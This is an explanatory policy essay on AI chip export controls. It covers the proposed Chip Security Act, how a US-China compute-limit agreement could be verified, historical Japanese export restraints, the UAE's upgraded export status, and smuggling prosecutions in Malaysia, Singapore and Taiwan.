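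The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill with the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in Clipper in 1994, and hardly anyone used the chip. Supporters reply in the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill prohibits a "kill switch", a means of disabling chips remotely. The June text is slightly weaker, stating only that nothing in the act directs the department to require one and leaving the department's other powers untouched. The comparison with Clipper seems overdrawn, because measuring how long a chip takes to reply is much less intrusive than reading its owner's data, but badly written software could still introduce a weakness.

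The June text also says that nothing in the act directs the department to require physical changes to the chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware but argues that faking the location of many thousands of chips at once would be hard. If so, the law would work better against a large data centre in China than against a university with a few dozen chips.

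Finding a smuggled chip would not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to confirm it has a valid licence before it can operate.

### Verifying an agreement to limit computing power

The same methods could help monitor an agreement between the United States and China, but a state would be a much stronger opponent than a smuggler. A smuggler has to deceive both inspectors and the host government, while a state that breaks an agreement controls the police, the telephone networks and often the companies concerned. It could also refuse to admit inspectors, though refusing would itself warn the other side.

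Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at declared data centres almost immediately if both governments let them in. This would show fairly well whether the declared chips stayed where they were, but not whether either country had others. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are already missing from official records, and China also makes its own. To find undeclared chips, the two states would have to monitor factories and compare their output with the declared stock, and factory records would not account for chips made before the monitoring began.

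A limit on training would be harder to verify. Suppose the agreement prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. At full speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the prohibited run would take about 28 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 438 million chip-hours a year, and its operator would have to account for about 94% of them to prove that it could not have hidden such a run. Developers are also learning to spread training across many sites, so if 20 similar data centres each left 6% unexplained, they could combine enough spare time for about 20 prohibited runs.

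Inspectors could check the accounts by repeating some of the declared work, but they would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can run models that answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Most of the other methods they examine would take years to develop.

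Both countries would also have to accept the same scrutiny. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States, so it would help Washington count American chips abroad but give it nothing to show Beijing about the much larger number at home. China would have little reason to trust replies signed with Nvidia's keys and timed by Nvidia's servers. It would probably want its own servers near American data centres, and the companies that own those data centres would have to let Chinese inspectors confirm that the chips inside were the ones replying.

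## Giving host governments and firms a reason to comply

Chips are much easier to check when the people being inspected want to pass. If a data centre must pass an inspection before it gets its next delivery of chips, its owner has a reason to let inspectors in, keep an inventory and turn away suspicious customers. Governments have tried to reward compliance with trade restrictions since at least the 1960s, and the United States is now trying something similar with AI chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

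### Self-enforcing arrangements

An arrangement is self-enforcing if each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, so no outsider has to enforce it. The tariff cuts that Downs and colleagues modelled worked this way, because the only penalty for cheating was losing the agreement.

A chip agreement has to give the host government and its firms separate reasons to comply. A government may gain investment, lower tariffs or closer military ties by stopping diversion. But a reseller that makes $5 million on an illegal shipment gets almost none of those benefits, so a deal that is excellent for Malaysia may give a reseller there no reason to stop.

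Even when a restriction raises profits across an industry, each firm may be able to earn more by cheating. Suppose ten chip makers each sell 100 million chips a year at $2.50, and each chip costs $2 to make, so each firm earns $50 million. They agree to sell only 80 million each, the price rises to $3.50, and each firm earns $120 million. If one of them goes back to selling 100 million, the price may fall only to $3.40, and that firm earns $140 million. Cheating brings it an extra $20 million a year if nobody reacts. If the others respond by abandoning their limits, its profit falls back to $50 million, which is $70 million less than it earned by cooperating. Firms will keep to the limits without outside enforcement only if the others would notice extra sales and respond.

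### How export restraints paid exporters

A voluntary export restraint is a limit that an exporting country places on its own sales at the request of the importing country. Like a tariff, it makes the goods scarcer and more expensive, but the exporters keep the extra money. In the example, a duty of $1 a chip would also raise the price to $3.50, but the US Treasury would collect $80 million on each firm's sales and the firm would earn only $40 million. Irwin points out that this gave Japanese chip makers a reason to prefer a restraint to antidumping duties in 1986.

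MITI's production cuts worked like a restraint and brought exporters large profits. Irwin cites reports that Japanese producers earned $1.2 billion on one-megabit DRAMs in 1988 alone, money they could spend on research and better products. Some of those profits came from strong demand for computers. Despite the prospect of profit, the firms ignored MITI for months, as the example of the ten firms would predict, because a firm that cut its sales on its own would have gained little.

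The 1981 car restraint dealt with this problem by giving each manufacturer its own limit, backed by the threat of compulsory licensing if exports exceeded it. A manufacturer that held back did not have to fear losing customers to a rival. The limits also applied to the number of cars, not their value, so Japanese manufacturers could earn more within their limits by exporting more expensive models, and they did. The United States had little legal basis for demanding these limits, because in 1980 the US International Trade Commission had found that imports were not a substantial cause of serious injury to the American car industry. Matsushita writes that American negotiators therefore only "explained" the industry's troubles to Japan and waited for it to act.

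Steel restraints depended even more on the exporters' own interests. In the late 1960s, while Congress was considering import limits, Japanese steelmakers promised the US Secretary of State that they would limit their exports. An American consumer group sued, and in 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that the president could negotiate such a promise but that the government could not enforce it by restricting imports. The steelmakers still had reasons to keep their word, because scarcer steel would sell for more and Congress might otherwise have passed harsher limits.

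Later steel deals show where such incentives fail and how governments can strengthen them. In 1983 Japan told exporters of specialty steel to limit their sales through an association, but some refused to join. An exporter outside the association could sell without limit at the higher price, so the government required every exporter to get approval. The 1984 agreement capped Japanese steel at 5.8% of the American market for five years, on condition that nobody took legal action under American trade or antitrust laws. American steelmakers who wanted to keep the cap therefore had a reason not to sue.

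Some exporters did not expect to profit from a restraint. Japan's textile federation sued its own government in the 1970s to stop it from enforcing export limits on synthetic textiles.

### Who paid for the chip restraint

The money came from buyers, who paid higher prices for DRAMs. Those prices helped the two remaining American sellers a great deal. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAMs reportedly provided as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. American computer makers, who had to buy the expensive chips, had not opposed the agreement in 1986, but in 1989 IBM, Tandem, Hewlett-Packard and others formed a lobby group against its price rules. The US trade representative told the group and the Semiconductor Industry Association to settle the matter between themselves. The two groups declared the price rules a success, and the governments left the rules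 out of the 1991 agreement. By Irwin's rough estimate, the rules had created about 2,300 jobs in chip making and eliminated about as many in computer manufacturing.

The high prices that rewarded Japanese firms for obeying MITI also attracted competitors. South Korean firms, which had made no commitments, entered the DRAM market faster because prices were high. Those prices funded their growth, and they later took much of the Japanese firms' business. American firms that had left the market did not start making DRAMs again. Motorola bought unfinished chips from Toshiba, assembled them in Malaysia and imported them under its own name, which avoided the antidumping duties.

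Nvidia gains less from export controls than Japanese chip makers gained from theirs. The Japanese firms limited their total output, whereas a ban on sales to China only removes one group of customers. When AI chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little because it can sell the same chip to an American buyer, but when they are plentiful, it loses the sale. Chips still become more expensive in China, but smugglers and Chinese chip makers such as Huawei earn the extra money, as Korean firms did in the 1980s.

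### What the UAE promised and received

On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into the group of countries it trusts most with sensitive exports, which includes its European allies and South Korea. The UAE had been in groups that US rules associate with missile and chemical weapons risks. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets approved Emirati recipients get many military items, satellites and industrial goods without individual licences.

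The UAE had made its main promises in May 2025. It would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE (White House statement in KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). It would also bring its national security rules closer to American ones and protect American technology from diversion. The US Department of Commerce said American companies would operate the data centres in the UAE. In return, the United States would support a planned 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, 2025).

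An outsider could check the investment promise by comparing data centres in the two countries. The promise about diversion is harder to check without knowing its terms. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), two House Democrats asked the Commerce Secretary for the text of any agreement on diversion and asked how the UAE had changed its conduct towards China.

It is also unclear how far the new status rewards the UAE for protecting chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but first cites its defence partnership and its support in the war against Iran. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes dozens of Emirati airstrikes and the interception of hundreds of missiles. It also notes that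 Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, and others bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company for $500 million in January 2025. The White House denies any conflict of interest. If the war or the investment earned the upgrade, other governments have little reason to think policing chips would earn them one.

The UAE is also unusually well placed to deliver what it promises. Sheikh Tahnoon, the president's brother, chairs G42, the country's main AI company. Rewarding G42 is therefore close to rewarding the government, and the government can easily direct G42. Malaysia would find this hard to copy, because its data centres have many private owners with different customers.

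### Why AI chips still go only to approved recipients

The UAE's upgrade would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because in July BIS was enforcing that requirement by destination only against countries outside the trusted group. Covington explains that BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by relying on the worldwide one that the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had left in the regulations.

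A shipment of AI chips is exempt from the requirement only if the final recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies (including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI) and their subsidiaries. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. The separate controls on Chinese-owned buyers and military uses still apply to everyone on the list.

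Other companies can apply to join the list, and BIS will consider their compliance records. This could give a private company a reason to protect chips whatever its government does. But Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* points out that BIS has not explained what an application should contain, so companies cannot yet tell which precautions would get them onto the list.

### What Washington can withdraw

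The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews them or the two firms become American companies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake to American investors. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). Emirati officials have reportedly indicated that G42 plans to sell most of its shares to American investors. The US government would then have more power over G42 and depend less on the UAE to supervise it.

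BIS can also remove other names from the list or lower the country's status again. It cannot take back chips that have already arrived, so its influence comes from the chips, repairs and newer models that the UAE still wants. That influence changes as deliveries proceed.

Suppose an operator earns $200 million from each yearly delivery if it follows the rules. It could make an extra $500 million by diverting one delivery, but would then receive no more. With four deliveries still to come, it would lose $800 million, more than it would gain. With only two to come, it would lose $400 million, so diversion would be profitable. After the final delivery, it has no future earnings to lose. A reward with a fixed end therefore becomes weaker as the end approaches. BIS could avoid this by approving small deliveries and allowing each new one only after checking the previous one.

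The April deadline gives BIS a chance to do so, but G42 can keep its approval by becoming an American company, without showing that its chips are still in place. BIS probably had a strong position in July, because only a first batch of chips had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Cutting G42 off later would also have drawbacks for the United States, which has military bases in the UAE and wants the $1.4 trillion in investment that the country has pledged.

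### The critics of the UAE rule

Just Security's main objection is that licences did more than limit the number of chips. BIS had also used them to impose security and reporting conditions, including limits on Chinese customers' remote access. Once a recipient no longer needs a licence, those conditions do not apply to its new chips.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) that it is inaccurate to suggest the company will relax its security, and that it will keep the system it designed with advice from the US government and Microsoft. Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that G42 also announced in February that it would track its chips cryptographically and verify who uses them, and that a senior State Department official praised this as a possible model.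 These measures could work well, but they are voluntary. A company that drops them may only risk losing future approvals, whereas BIS can punish a company for breaking a licence condition.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power has since addressed part of the objection. It covers data centres in any foreign country, and it probably applies to the approved recipients too, because their approval does not override controls on use. A Chinese company could still rent up to 12 million TPP from G42 without triggering the rule.

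In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that the UAE is the only country in the trusted group that belongs to none of the international export control groups. She adds that traders have long diverted controlled goods through the UAE to China and Iran, and that Commerce Department staff reportedly warned against the change. BIS answers in the rule that the UAE has its own system of trade controls and works closely with an American export control officer stationed there. On the supporting side, the New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* recommends that the two countries make chip trackers a formal part of their rules, which would be firmer than relying on G42's promise.

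### Malaysia's permits and disclosure plans

Other host governments have acted under their own laws without receiving anything like the UAE's new status. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025). The trade ministry used an existing law, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which has a section covering goods not on the country's control list. Anyone who knows or suspects that the chips may be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them.

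Malaysia had already held the authority for 15 years, and American pressure best explains why it acted when it did. A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Washington planned to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia. The ministry told companies to follow international obligations so as to avoid secondary sanctions, which are penalties on outsiders who deal with a sanctioned party.

The permits added little capacity. A smuggler who labels servers as something else will not apply for one, and the government still kept no record of who had imported the chips. Export permits also do not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had bought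 chips for its own use in data centres.

The planned disclosure rules would fill part of this gap by making companies report who operates each data centre, where it is and how many AI chips it brings in. They may be less effective at identifying users. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Jakarta Post (*Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026) that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators only provide space and power for other companies' machines and may not know who uses the computing capacity.

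Malaysia became more willing to investigate within two weeks. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request, The Straits Times reported. By 24 November, the day after BIS moved to blacklist Megaspeed, government agencies were checking Speedmatrix and the minister was referring questions about a police investigation to a colleague. The timing again points to American pressure, though the public scandal around Megaspeed also grew in those two weeks.

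### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors charge people with defrauding server suppliers by lying about who would use the goods. These charges apparently do not require proof that anyone broke American law.

The largest case involves the Aperia Group. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three of its executives conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers that went on to Malaysia. Police have seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a bungalow worth S$55 million, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. By November 2026 Singapore had charged five people and six companies, but the courts have not yet ruled. Two of the companies had bought 917 servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, from Aperia for more than $100 million, according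 to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*.

Singapore already had the law and capable investigators, so the case is mainly evidence that the government was willing to use them. Its home affairs minister said the investigation began with an anonymous tip that did not come from any country, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. But prosecutors brought the first charges in February 2025, a month after American lawmakers called for strict licensing for countries that did not crack down on shipments to China. The tip may have provided the evidence, and American attention may have made it harder to ignore.

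Prosecutors can use fraud law only if somebody lied to a supplier. If the supplier never asks who will use the servers, or its staff already know, they may have no case. American know-your-customer rules help Singapore because they lead suppliers to ask questions that smugglers have to answer falsely.

### Taiwan's smuggling charges

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and two Super Micro employees. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan, so the authorities stopped 43% of the servers in this scheme. Prosecutors want a five-year sentence for Chang, whom they accuse of authorising the chips' release.

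He is charged with forgery and breach of trust, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, which calls the case Taiwan's first known crackdown on this trade. Like Singapore, Taiwan has used ordinary criminal law against people who deceived companies. It also had help from one of those companies, Super Micro, which says its cooperation led to the arrest of its two employees.

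Taiwan has strong reasons of its own to keep advanced chips from China, which claims the island as its territory. Taiwan's chip industry also depends on American designers and equipment, and Taiwanese prosecutors brought their charges five months after American prosecutors brought their own Super Micro case. The Taiwanese charges show a new willingness to enforce chip controls, but it is unclear from the evidence how much of it was due to American influence.

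### Whether rewards weaken the restriction

Supporters of rewards assume a host values American chips more than the business it would have to give up. This is plausible for the UAE, whose ambassador says it is "all-in on American tech". It is less certain for Malaysian data centre operators, which get much of their business from Chinese customers. Better access to chips would help those operators only if they could find other customers.

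The host government must also be able to get its firms to comply, which is easy with G42 but hard with small resellers. BIS can partly avoid this problem by rewarding companies directly, as the approved list does, but a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment doesn't need a good record.

Rewards also work only if the United States notices a breach and then stops deliveries. Without inventories and inspections, BIS would go on rewarding a host whose chips were disappearing. The United States must also be prepared to keep supplying hosts that behave well, but according to Just Security, the UAE's status could be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington.

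Even if all this works, the reward may increase the number of chips that reach China. Suppose a host receives 50,000 chips a year and 10% of them, or 5,000, reach China. The United States then offers it 500,000 chips a year, the number the UAE might be allowed to import, according to Reuters' sources in 2025. In return, the host cuts diversion to 2%, but 10,000 chips now reach China. Diversion would have to fall below 1% for the reward to reduce the number reaching China.

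Combs reports that Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that refusing chips to friendly countries would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. If so, a strict policy would also make the United States lose its influence over their data centres. This argument is stronger where Chinese suppliers can offer enough good chips to replace Nvidia's. It justifies special treatment less well when many countries can make it. According to Just Security, Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states are likely to ask for what the UAE received. Each new exception would give BIS more places to watch.

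The United States could reward governments with something other than chips, such as lower tariffs, to avoid adding to the number of chips at risk. But a tariff cut mostly helps exporters, and a Malaysian data centre that turned away its Chinese tenants would still lose their rent.
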